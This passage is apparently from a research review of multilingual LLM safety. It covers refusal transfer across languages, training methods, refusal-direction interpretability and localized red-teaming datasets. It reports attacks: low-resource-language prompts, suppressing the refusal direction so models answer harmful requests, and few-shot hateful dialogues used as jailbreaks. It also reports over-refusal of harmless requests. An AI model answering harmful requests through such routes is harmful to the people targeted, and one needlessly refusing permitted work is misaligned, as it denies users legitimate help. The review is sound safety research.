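Shen and colleagues blame the gap on the shortage of low-resource text in pretraining. They tested this with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. After the same SFT, ALMA's harmful rate was 68.2% in the low-resource languages and 55.0% in the high-resource ones. Both rates are 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's, so the gap did not narrow. If scarce low-resource text were the cause, extra text should have helped most in the low-resource languages, but ALMA may have had too little low-resource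 text to show this.

Several other things could explain why later attempts did better. Llama 2 was a weaker model in general. The team also left irrelevant replies out of its harmful rates, so after SFT the rates cover only 28% of replies in low-resource languages. Finally, the team translated every reply back into English before judging it, which adds errors.

The training data were also weak. In the audit of Anthropic's data, only about 12% of the preferred replies to harmful prompts were acceptable. If Shen and colleagues used those replies as released, SFT trained the model on many bad answers in every language, which would explain why the results were poor even in the high-resource languages.

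RefusEU also had an easier set of "low-resource" languages, such as Polish and Czech, but this can't explain the MSafeTemp results, because that test also includes Hausa and Urdu. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers fell from 8.7% to 3.6% in Hausa and from 22.8% to 1.5% in Urdu, with no safety examples in either language. The later models didn't need earlier refusal training either. An Apertus model straight from pretraining reached 3.3% after SFT, about the same as the finished version did. Better pretraining and cleaner data are therefore the most likely reasons, though no experiment has changed one while holding the other fixed.

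### Using English as the target

If translated pairs are noisy, a training method that relies on them less might work better. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, tried this with only 100 English pairs, machine-translated into six languages to make 700 in all. For each question, they calculated how strongly the model prefers the safe reply to the unsafe one:

$$g = \frac{1}{n_s}\log p_s - \frac{1}{n_u}\log p_u$$

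Here $p_s$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the safe and unsafe replies, and $n_s$ and $n_u$ are the replies' lengths in tokens (words or pieces of words). Dividing by length keeps replies from looking improbable just because they are long. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. This means that in English, each token of the safe reply was on average about 4.9 times as probable as a token of the unsafe reply, while in Swahili it was only 1.05 times as probable.

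DPO would try to widen the Swahili gap using the translated replies alone. MPO instead trains the model to bring the Swahili gap close to its own English gap on the same question, by minimizing

$$(\beta g_{\text{Swahili}} - g_{\text{English}})^2$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed scaling factor. A second term keeps the model's internal handling of English from changing much. The table shows Llama's ASR on MultiJail after training on the same 700 pairs.

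| Method | English | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 14.6% | 16.8% | 52.4% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| SFT | 12.7% | 8.6% | 31.4% | 31.8% | 39.4% |
| DPO | 6.4% | 2.5% | 15.9% | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| MPO | 2.2% | 1.9% | 4.8% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

With SFT and DPO, the Swahili pairs seem to have made no difference in Swahili, as in Shen and colleagues' experiments. On AdvBench prompts, however, DPO lowered the Swahili attack success rate (ASR) from 49% to 18%. When the team used the Bengali gap as the target instead of the English gap, the average ASR rose to 58%, compared with 32% for the untrained model.

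MPO's advantage may depend on what counts as a successful attack. Zhao and colleagues treated only a meaningful refusal as a failed attack, so an irrelevant reply counted as a successful one. *How I Aligned Your Model* retested the published MPO model on MultiJail with a different judge and found no improvement. The average rate of harmful answers outside English was 3.3% for the original Llama and 3.9% for the MPO version. The original model had scored around 35% in Zhao and colleagues' test, and the somewhat different languages in the two tests can't explain that gap. MPO may mainly have turned irrelevant replies into proper refusals, which is useful but isn't the same as preventing harmful answers.

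More data might not have helped. As Zhao and colleagues increased the number of pairs per language, every method showed diminishing returns, and some of the older methods eventually got worse.

### Who bears the cost of safety training?

Safety training can make a model less useful by making it refuse harmless requests or comply but leave out useful detail. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured both effects by comparing four released models with copies that had the refusal direction removed. Each pair answered harmless prompts that sound sensitive, and a judge model chose the more helpful reply. The "safety cost" is the share of comparisons that the altered copy won. The other languages are Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

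| Model | Safety cost, English | Safety cost, average of five other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | 47.1% |

The researchers conclude that people who use other languages consistently lose more reply quality to safety training. Their figures support this for Gemma and Qwen2.5, but Llama shows almost no difference and Qwen3 shows the reverse. A loss rate below 50% means that the safety-trained model usually gave the better reply. This is partly because removing the refusal direction also does some damage, so the comparison between languages is more informative than the absolute figures.

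Gemma refused 22% of the hardest harmless prompts in English and 53% in Vietnamese. Its gap between English and the other languages fell from 19 points to 6 on ordinary requests that don't sound sensitive, and Qwen2.5's gap disappeared. The extra refusals in other languages thus come mostly from how these two models handle sensitive topics, not from weaker language skills.

Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 6.7% of English MultiJail prompts and about 7% of those in the other five languages, so it seems nearly as well protected in those languages as in English. This seems to conflict with Yoon and colleagues' explanation that Qwen3's penalty is smaller outside English because its safety training fails to take effect there.

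Their most useful experiment on training data is a smaller one. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B from the pretrained model on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, adding 20,000 ordinary instructions for one copy and 20,000 English safety examples for the other. The safety examples came from two datasets that Olmo 3 also uses. The safety cost was highest in English, the only language in the safety data, at 57.9%. It was between 39.5% and 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai.

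Olmo-3-7B over-refused most in English until it was trained on safety data in 44 languages. After that, it over-refused most in the other languages. Adding safety examples in a new language may protect its speakers better but also cause more needless refusals. Olmo's training already included harmless examples in those languages, which are the obvious remedy, but they weren't enough.

### How many languages are enough, and which?

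Existing results suggest that whether adding languages closes the gap depends on the model. RefusEU's 8B model did better when trained on English alone than on all 12 languages together, while the 70B model needed examples in the lower-resource languages to get below 1%. Nobody has published a training experiment that increases the number of languages step by step while keeping the total number of examples fixed.

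Training on RefusEU's twelve languages may also reduce harmful answers in other languages. MSafeTemp tested a published RefusEU version of Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail and found an average rate of harmful answers of 0.0% across nine non-English languages. Eight of those languages, including Thai, Bengali and Swahili, are not in RefusEU. But that score is hard to interpret without an over-refusal rate.

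CREST (2025) relies on the same kind of transfer, training a guard model on 13 languages for use in 100. But a guard model only has to label requests as harmful, so its success wouldn't prove that a chatbot would refuse them in the other 87 languages.

The proportion of safety examples may matter as much as the number of languages. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha et al., 2024) varied that proportion for both SFT and DPO, using prompts that people had annotated in eight languages. Varying it within each of RefusEU's language mixes would help separate the effect of the proportion from the effect of the mix.

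English is the best-supported language to start with, though French did nearly as well in the RefusEU runs. The evidence then favours adding languages that the model can use but is weak in. Hausa and Zulu gained less from examples in other languages than Basque did, and Slovenian and Slovak had the most left to gain after English-only training of the 70B model. A developer can find such languages by training on English first and then testing the others, as long as they also count needless refusals and garbled replies.

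## Why does refusal carry over to some languages and not others?

After safety training in 44 languages, Apertus-8B refused harmful requests reliably in Basque but less reliably in Hausa and Zulu, though none of the three was among the 44. Counting harmful answers can't explain this difference, because a harmful answer looks the same whether the model failed to detect the harm in the request or detected it and answered anyway. To distinguish these cases, researchers measure what happens inside a model as it reads a request.

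### What the refusal direction measures

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represents the text so far. To find the refusal direction, researchers record these numbers for many harmful prompts and many harmless ones, average each group, and subtract:

$$r = \text{average}_{\text{harmful}} - \text{average}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. If activations average (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the difference is (4, 0), so the averages differ only in the first number. A new prompt's score is how far its activation lies in that direction. An activation of (4, 7) scores 4, which is closer to the harmful average of 5 than to the harmless average of 1.

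Subtracting two averages always gives a direction, even if it has nothing to do with refusal. To test the direction, researchers strengthen or weaken the signal along it while the model answers, and count the refusals. If the direction controls refusal, a stronger signal should produce more refusals and a weaker one fewer, while a random direction should have much less effect. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction passed this test in English.

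### One direction for many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the English direction also governs refusal in other languages. This team, which is not the one that made XSafety, built a dataset called PolyRefuse by machine-translating AdvBench, two similar sets of harmful prompts and a set of ordinary instructions into 13 languages.

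Suppressing the English refusal direction largely eliminated refusals in all the languages tested. Suppressing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had much the same effect. Strengthening the English direction increased refusals. Gemma 2 9B then answered no harmful prompts in most languages, and the share it answered in Yoruba fell from 58% to 28%.

The directions for different languages are roughly parallel, probably because of how models process text. According to *LASA* (2026), a model's middle layers group prompts by meaning, while its earlier and later layers group them by language. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) found the same pattern in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's language, out of six, with 99.6% accuracy from the activations in an early layer. Its accuracy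 fell to 40% in the middle layers and rose to 96% near the end. If a model processes the meaning of a request in layers where the language hardly matters, refusal training in English should affect other languages too.

But Llama 3.1 8B still answered 83% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to poor separation, meaning that the activations for harmful and harmless prompts lie too close together outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, $a$ is its average distance from prompts of the same kind and $b$ its average distance from prompts of the other kind. The score is the average over all prompts of

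$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A separation score near 1 means the two groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The table shows the separation score, followed by the compliance rate, the share of harmful prompts the model did not refuse.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 / 1.9% | 0.22 / 3.5% | 0.23 / 11.9% | 0.24 / 10.0% | 0.32 / 82.9% |
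| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 / 9.6% | 0.24 / 13.5% | 0.20 / 14.9% | 0.21 / 21.0% | 0.29 / 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 / 0.4% | 0.29 / 1.4% | 0.28 / 3.1% | 0.28 / 4.5% | 0.23 / 56.6% |

English has the best separation in all three models. Yoruba comes second in two of them, ahead of German, even though those two models refused most harmful prompts in German and few in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues point out that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even if the group lies close to the harmless prompts. If this explains Yoruba's rank, the score is an unreliable guide to whether a model will refuse.

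### Belarusian, Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in PolyRefuse with very few resources. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Tajik (a close relative of Persian) and Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia). The resource classes in the table run from 0, the lowest, to 5. All results are for one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

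| Language | Resource class | Compliance | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Here compliance rises as separation falls, except that Bashkir and Tajik are in reverse order. But the score for Yoruba is 0.085, compared with 0.29 in the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, which refused less often. The score must therefore also depend on something else, perhaps the layer where the researchers measure it. Ivanova found that the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English direction in layers after the one used for these scores, and the Tajik direction in layers before it.

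Not every reply that counted as compliance was harmful. In Belarusian, the attack success rate was only about 16%.

To compare how well directions transfer, Ivanova had to allow for these very different starting points. If a model already answers 92% of harmful Tajik prompts, suppressing refusal can raise that by eight points at most. The normalized effect divides the change in compliance by the room left for it to rise:

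$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppressing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 0.24 to 0.99, an increase of 0.75 out of a possible 0.76, so the effect is 0.99. In Tajik, compliance rose by only seven percentage points, but that was almost 90% of the possible increase. The next table shows the effect for every pair of languages, calculated from Ivanova's unrounded compliance rates.

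| Source of the direction | Effect in English | In Belarusian | In Tajik | In Bashkir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.91 | −1.30 |

Ivanova concludes that directions from languages where the model rarely refuses do not reliably affect refusal in any language. The Bashkir results support this, but the Tajik direction had a considerable effect in Belarusian. The formula also exaggerates changes when compliance has little room to rise. The −1.30 for Bashkir is a 16-point fall in compliance divided by only 12 points of room. Still, suppressing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more often in Bashkir, so that direction can't be a good measure of refusal.

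The reason may be statistical. Before averaging, Wang and colleagues discard harmful prompts that a model shows no inclination to refuse. Ivanova followed their method, so few prompts may have been left to average in a language where the model refuses only one in ten.

The English direction had a strong effect in all four languages, so the model has a refusal mechanism that works in Tajik and Bashkir, but harmful prompts in those languages seldom trigger it. Strengthening the English direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Similarly, *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) restored refusals in Hausa, Igala, Igbo and Yoruba with activations from English alone, though this failed under some conditions. But such results do not show that a model detected the harm, because a strong enough refusal signal can make it refuse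 harmless requests too.

### Do models miss the harm or fail to act on it?

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested the same three models as Wang and colleagues. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba).

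The team computed a direction from the high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. In most languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one over 85% of the time. This was often true even in languages where the models rarely refused. But harmful prompts in the low-resource languages had lower scores, so fewer reached the level at which the models usually refuse.

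A small amount of data in the target language helped correct this. The team used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in that language to train a classifier on prompt activations. The classifier's output determined whether to strengthen or suppress the direction for each prompt. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. Without these examples, the method still improved Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse.

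In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled about two thirds of the harmful prompts that still got through, whereas in Gemma nearly all the remaining failures were classifier errors. Gemma also initially refused 70% of harmful prompts in the low-resource languages, compared with 29% for Qwen and 33% for Llama. According to *When Safety Speaks a Language*, internal features linked to safety are closely tied to those for language in the late layers of Llama and Qwen, but mostly separate from them in Gemma. This may be why Gemma's refusals carry over better, though three models are too few to establish it.

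Kompella and Mahajan also found cases where the model detected harm but did not refuse. In Sarvam-30B, the harm directions for English and five Indian languages were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 (1 means exactly parallel). But the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was much larger in English, at 37 units compared with 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. Strengthening the direction made the model refuse 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, compared with about 13% for a random direction. It made the model refuse only 4% of harmless prompts.

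*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that refusal failed in two ways in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For languages such as Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, a simple classifier could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the models' activations, but the signal was often too weak to trigger refusal. In the lowest-resource languages, the difference in activations faded, and for Yoruba and Zulu the classifier performed close to chance in the late layers. Ifebi and colleagues note that these findings are correlational, since they didn't intervene in the models to confirm that a weak signal caused the failures.

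Aziz and colleagues could still detect harm in Yoruba prompts in two of the same models. They used earlier layers, which may explain part of the disagreement. Their harmful and harmless prompts were probably also easier to tell apart. In PolyRefuse, the harmless prompts are general instructions on different subjects from the harmful ones, so a model could separate the two by recognizing a few alarming words. In Minionese, each harmless prompt is a copy of a harmful one with the harmful phrase replaced, so the model has to understand the part that changed. If this difference in prompts explains the results, the models may recognize roughly what a harmful Yoruba request is about without understanding what the user wants.

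Kompella and Mahajan also used matched pairs, so this objection doesn't apply to their results. But Sarvam-30B's developers built it for Indian languages, and it presumably understands Tamil much better than Llama understands Yoruba.

### Missing safety examples or weak pretraining?

Refusal could fail to carry over to a language because of mismatched generalization, in which a model understands the language but has seen too few refusals in it. Weak pretraining in that language could also be the cause, because it leaves the model without a clear sign that a request is harmful.

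In MPO, Zhao and colleagues used the reward gap, which is a model's per-token preference for safe replies over unsafe ones. This gap is consistent with both explanations. The table lists the gap, then the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 translated questions.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.58 / 9% | 0.36 / 22% | 0.60 / 15% | 0.29 / 50% | 0.04 / 55% | 0.05 / 57% |
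| Gemma 2 9B | 2.32 / 0% | 0.69 / 9% | 0.76 / 4% | 0.44 / 14% | 0.42 / 24% | 0.41 / 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.87 / 13% | 1.81 / 9% | 0.78 / 20% | 0.69 / 21% | 0.14 / 69% | 0.20 / 98% |

Within each model, a larger gap almost always goes with a lower ASR. Qwen, whose main languages are English and Chinese, has a large gap in both. This pattern is expected, since a model with a stronger preference for safe replies gives more of them, but the gap doesn't show where the preference comes from. A small gap in Swahili could come from a shortage of Swahili safety examples or from weak Swahili in general, because a model that has learned little of the language may assign about the same probability to any two Swahili replies.

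Some evidence points more clearly to pretraining. In Shen and colleagues' tests of Llama 2, Meta's chat training raised the share of relevant replies from 33% to 91% in high-resource languages, but only from 25% to 37% in low-resource ones. In low-resource languages, the model often failed to follow the request at all, so the problem wasn't limited to safety. Akinode and colleagues found that even harmless prompts got more off-target replies in African languages than in English. Qwen2.5 7B, one of the models Aziz and colleagues tested, scored 26.9% in Swahili on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing would give 25%.

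Other results are hard to explain by weak pretraining alone. Sarvam-30B refused unevenly across the languages it was built for. Adding safety examples in 44 other languages, but no Basque text, nearly eliminated harmful answers in Basque. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) also reports that safety learned from high-resource languages did not transfer reliably unless the training included some data in the target language.

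*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested understanding more directly by asking models to summarize the goal of each harmful request in English. Four models with 3 to 14 billion weights correctly identified the goals of 99.2% of requests in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. When the models understood a lower-resource request, they gave harmful answers 71.0% of the time, about the same as for those requests in English (67.9%). When they didn't, the rate was 53.7%, compared with 63.8% for the same requests in English. Poor understanding therefore made harmful answers less common, probably because a model can't give much help with a request it has misread. However, these models answered most harmful requests even in English, so their refusal rates had little room to fall in other languages. The summaries and answers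 also came from separate runs, so a model may have understood a request in one run and not in the other.

Both explanations may apply. Pretraining affects how strong a signal a harmful request produces, and refusal training affects how strong that signal must be before the model refuses. If most refusal examples are in English, a threshold that suits English may be too high for Swahili. More Swahili text could strengthen the signal, while a few safety examples could adjust the threshold, as they did in Aziz and colleagues' experiments. But examples can help only a little if there is hardly any signal. In Amharic, Qwen2.5 7B refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, and the 64 local examples raised its refusals of harmful prompts only to 32%.

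### Experiments that could separate them

The clearest experiment would be to train four versions of one model, with either a little or a lot of Tajik pretraining text, and with or without Tajik safety examples. All four would get the same English refusal training. If missing examples are the main problem, adding them should help even the versions with little Tajik text. If weak pretraining is the main problem, extra text alone should let refusal carry over from English. In Shen and colleagues' comparison of Llama 2 with ALMA, only the pretraining differed, and both models had safety data in the low-resource languages.

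An easier experiment would be to remove every example in a language the model knows well, such as French, from the refusal training. If the model still refused harmful prompts in French, a lack of examples in a language would not be enough on its own to cause failures. Olmo's public training data would make this experiment possible. Olmo rarely gives harmful answers in French, which suggests that it would still mostly refuse.

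Researchers could also repeat the summary test with a model that refuses nearly everything harmful in English, using matched harmful and harmless requests. They would compare refusals only on requests the model summarized correctly in both languages. Any remaining gap would have to come from something other than misreading the request.

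## Is translated data enough for harms that depend on culture?

A model can process the literal meaning of a request correctly and still fail to detect the harm in it. The German word *Passdeutsche*, literally "passport Germans", sounds like a neutral term for people with German citizenship, but the far right uses it as an insult for naturalized citizens. Someone translating an English prompt into German would have little reason to choose this word, so a dataset built by translation could contain thousands of German prompts without including it.

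### What translation leaves out

Names, dates and euphemisms cause similar problems. German and Austrian security services classify the Identitarian Movement as right-wing extremist, but a model that has learned mainly about American extremists may treat it as an ordinary association. A threat to repeat Indonesia's mass killings of 1965–66 can mention only the year, and a reader who doesn't know the history would miss it. "Welfare tourism" sounds like a travel topic, but in Swiss politics it is an accusation against asylum seekers.

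Even a correctly translated prompt can have little local meaning. For *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) machine-translated two English safety datasets into Indonesian and checked 100 of the translations. One dataset had poor fluency, and the other kept too many foreign references. A native speaker then edited the prompts, replacing "Africans" with "Papuans" in prompts about prejudice, and the American social security number with the NIK, Indonesia's national identity number, which users are much more likely to request from an Indonesian chatbot.

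Some acts are harmful only under certain laws or customs. Mocking the king is ordinary comedy in Britain and a crime in Thailand. In the earlier examples, most outsiders would recognize the harm once someone explained the reference, but here British and Thai people can know all the same facts and still disagree about whether a model should write a joke about the king.

### Global and local harms in the Aya set

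In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) built a dataset that separates harmful prompts by whether recognizing the harm takes local knowledge. They paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write about 900 harmful prompts per language. The writers worked from a list of harm categories, translated each prompt into English and labelled it "global" or "local". A global prompt is one that people everywhere would recognize as harmful, such as a question about using a household product for suicide. Recognizing the harm in a local prompt takes some knowledge of a culture or its history. One Filipino prompt assumes that the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, should not receive an education.

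The Aya red-teaming set has 7,419 prompts, and their writers labeled 2,529 of them (34%) as local. The local share ranges from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. It is 42% in English, so English has local harms too. Some of the variation may come from how the writers understood the instructions.

The team then tested whether training on global harms helps with local harms, and vice versa. They took 50 global and 50 local prompts per language in six of the languages, used a language model to generate more by rewording them, and trained an early version of the Aya 23 8B model on different selections of these prompts. The table shows how often the model answered harmfully after SFT alone and after SFT followed by DPO. The first row is derived from the reductions the team reports.

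| Safety examples | Local harms (SFT / with DPO) | Global harms (SFT / with DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global only | 11.4% / 10.7% | 12.7% / 12.2% |
| Local only | 10.9% / 7.6% | 11.0% / 8.0% |
| Both | 10.5% / 10.6% | 12.6% / 12.9% |

Training on global harms alone cut harmful answers to local prompts by more than half. This supports the view that models learn a fairly general concept of harm, because the training included no examples of refusing local requests. Local examples did at least as well on both kinds of harm, and clearly better with DPO. Perhaps they are more varied, or a model that learns to refuse subtle requests has little trouble with obvious ones. But the advantage is small after SFT alone, and adding global examples made the DPO model worse at refusing global harms, which is hard to explain. The result for local examples needs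 to be replicated before anyone builds a dataset around it.

GPT-4 judged these answers and probably missed a lot of harm. Native speakers rated a sample of the same models' answers and found about twice as much, with 56.7% harmful before training and 30.5% after SFT and DPO, compared with 30.8% and 14.4% in GPT-4's ratings. Training reduced harm by both measures. The team thinks GPT-4 may have missed more of the local harms, but the comparison combines global and local prompts, so it doesn't show whether this happened. If it did, the table's similar rates for global and local harms would be misleading.

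French was also an exception. Harmful answers in French fell by 32% overall after training on both kinds of harm, the smallest drop of the six languages, but harmful answers to local French prompts increased. The team had no explanation for this.

### Putting local names into translated prompts

Paying native speakers to write prompts is slow and expensive. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes a cheaper method, used for the localized part of the MSafeTemp dataset. A language model wrote a "cultural card" for each language, listing local groups, organizations, events, public figures and sensitive ideas. The lists for the training languages had 19 to 68 entries. Another model then checked which entries could sensibly fill the blanks in a translated template, and a generator rewrote the request around the chosen entry.

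Only 27% of the HarmBench templates could take a local name, because many harmful requests, such as those about software flaws, have no obvious local version. The process produced 9,463 localized HarmBench prompts in 58 languages, about 160 per language, and a larger set from WildGuardMix in 43 languages.

In one German example, the original English prompt was about students bullying a classmate. One of the five translated versions was about football fans harassing a referee. The localized version was about the Identitarian Movement, a real extremist movement, harassing "passport Germans", a vulnerable group. Olmo-3-7B refused all five translated versions but answered the localized one.

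That example is not typical of the larger models. The next table shows their average rates of harmful answers.

| Model | HarmBench, translated / localized | WildGuard, translated / localized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3% / 0.1% | 0.3% / 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% / 0.3% | 0.5% / 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2% / 2.6% | 3.2% / 1.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.2% / 2.6% | 5.6% / 4.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7% / 12.1% | 10.7% / 10.8% |
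| Apertus-8B | 10.1% / 12.4% | 10.5% / 8.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 13.1% / 5.9% | 14.2% / 9.3% |

Local names clearly lowered the attack success rate (ASR) for five of the seven models on HarmBench and six of the seven on WildGuard. On HarmBench, the difference for GPT-OSS-20B was too small to be sure of, and Apertus-8B did worse. A known extremist group or an ethnic slur may be a stronger warning sign than the generic phrase it replaces.

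The choice of templates may also explain part of the drop. The translated averages for HarmBench match those for the full set of templates, while the localized averages can only include templates that accept a local name. If models already refuse requests about ethnic groups more readily than requests about software, they would look safer on localized prompts even if the names made no difference.

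Some languages also had large increases that the averages over 58 languages don't show. In Hausa, the localized rate was higher than the translated one for seven of the eight models tested. The rate went from 11.0% with translated prompts to 19.9% with localized ones for Llama, from 5.8% to 10.2% for Gemma, and from 11.1% to 38.6% for the newer Apertus-v1.5-8B, which isn't in the table. These models may have learned too little about Hausa-speaking societies to recognize the names as a warning. But no Hausa speaker checked the prompts, so errors in the cultural card could also explain the increases.

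### Similar rates, different failures

The MSafeTemp team avoided the problem with the templates in a smaller experiment, which compared two versions of the same requests in 12 languages using Apertus-8B and Olmo-3.1-32B. They added a third version that inserted the local name but kept the rest of the wording fixed, to separate the effect of the name from the effect of rewriting the sentence.

| Version | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
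|---|---|---|
| Generic words | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Local name, rewritten | 13.9% | 14.4% |
| Local name, fixed wording | 13.1% | 13.3% |

Local names changed how often the models failed by less than three percentage points, but they had more effect on which requests the models failed on. Of the requests that got a harmful answer in at least one version, generic or localized, only 45% got one in both versions from Apertus and 40% from Olmo. About 45% of the rest got a harmful answer only with the local name.

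Of every 100 requests that succeed in at least one version, about 43 succeed in both, 31 only with generic words and 26 only with local names. The totals are close, at 74 for the generic version and 69 for the localized one, but testing only the generic prompts would miss the 26 that succeed only with local names. Adding local names can even lower the average success rate, if the names stop more requests from succeeding than they help.

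Any change of words could produce some of the same disagreement, so the results don't establish the team's conclusion that localized prompts expose failures that translation can't. On the WildGuard test, the team found that trying only one set of words per template missed about half of the templates that some set of words could break. Comparing two batches of generic words would show how much disagreement to expect without any cultural change. Until someone does this, the 45% is an upper estimate of what culture adds.

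### Who checked the localized prompts?

The human check on MSafeTemp consists of 15 completed forms from people who work in AI safety or content moderation. Each reviewer rated 40 prompts in a language they spoke natively or fluently, half labeled harmful and half labeled benign. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels and rated how well the cultural details fitted the setting at an average of 4.46 out of 5. The lowest scores for cultural fit were 3.23 in Greek and 3.72 in Swiss German.

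Seven of the 11 languages had one reviewer and four had two. The two Ukrainian reviewers gave the same verdict on only 27 of 40 labels. Reviewers could also give a cultural score to any prompt with cultural details, not just localized ones. The English reviewers' scores averaged 4.86, even though MSafeTemp has no localized prompts in English. The check shows that the data are mostly sensible in a few languages, nearly all of them European. It provides little evidence about the languages where models probably know least about local groups and events.

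### Tests made for Indonesia

IndoSafety relies more on people to write and check prompts. Its makers extended an existing harm taxonomy with region-specific categories that cover ethnic groups, religion, disputed history, the supernatural, separatism, Indonesian public figures and institutions, and misuse of Pancasila, the state philosophy. They wrote 321 prompts for these categories, generated more with a language model, and checked every result by hand. They used a less restrictive model because GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 refused to help with the sensitive topics. Of the dataset's 2,514 prompts, 1,042 are specific to Indonesia.

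The team tested ten models and used GPT-4o to judge their answers. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5.2% for Google's Gemma 2 9B to 36.7% for Sailor2, a model built for Southeast Asia. Region-specific topics were among the three areas with the most unsafe answers.

Adapting a model to local languages did not make it safe. SahabatAI, which developers adapted from Gemma 2 9B for Indonesian, gave unsafe answers to 13.6% of the prompts in formal Indonesian, compared with 4.4% for Gemma itself. SahabatAI's rate rose to 26.6% in Javanese and 34.8% in Sundanese. Further training on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals, and this may have happened to Gemma as its Indonesian improved.

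Azmi and colleagues then trained Sailor2 on the 2,014 prompts not set aside for testing, all in formal Indonesian and paired with safe answers from GPT-4o. The test included 123 region-specific prompts in each language variety. Unsafe answers to these fell from 57 to 11 in formal Indonesian, from 60 to 15 in Javanese and from 54 to 15 in Sundanese. What the model learned about Indonesian culture therefore carried over to related languages, even though the training data had no examples in them.

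This experiment doesn't show that the local prompts were necessary. The training set combined general and Indonesian harms, and the team didn't train a second model on the general ones alone. The test also has no harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, so it can't rule out that the model became too cautious about religion or history in general.

### Singapore's languages and automatic adaptation

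*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SGToxicGuard, a dataset in English, Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, the English-based vernacular of Singapore. In its main task, one speaker makes a hateful statement about a social group and the model writes the other speaker's reply. The set has between 1,581 and 2,563 such statements per language. The team ran the test once without examples and once after showing the model two dialogues with hateful replies, which works as a kind of jailbreak. The table gives the share of hateful replies without and then with the examples.

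| Model | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | 0.3% / 8.8% | 0.1% / 26.4% | 0.9% / 61.5% | 1.0% / 39.7% | 0.1% / 58.4% |
| SeaLLM | 2.9% / 2.3% | 8.8% / 16.6% | 7.5% / 11.0% | 1.2% / 2.7% | 14.6% / 19.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% / 3.7% | 0.7% / 3.9% | 1.6% / 14.3% | 1.9% / 12.7% | 4.0% / 14.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.4% / 0.5% |

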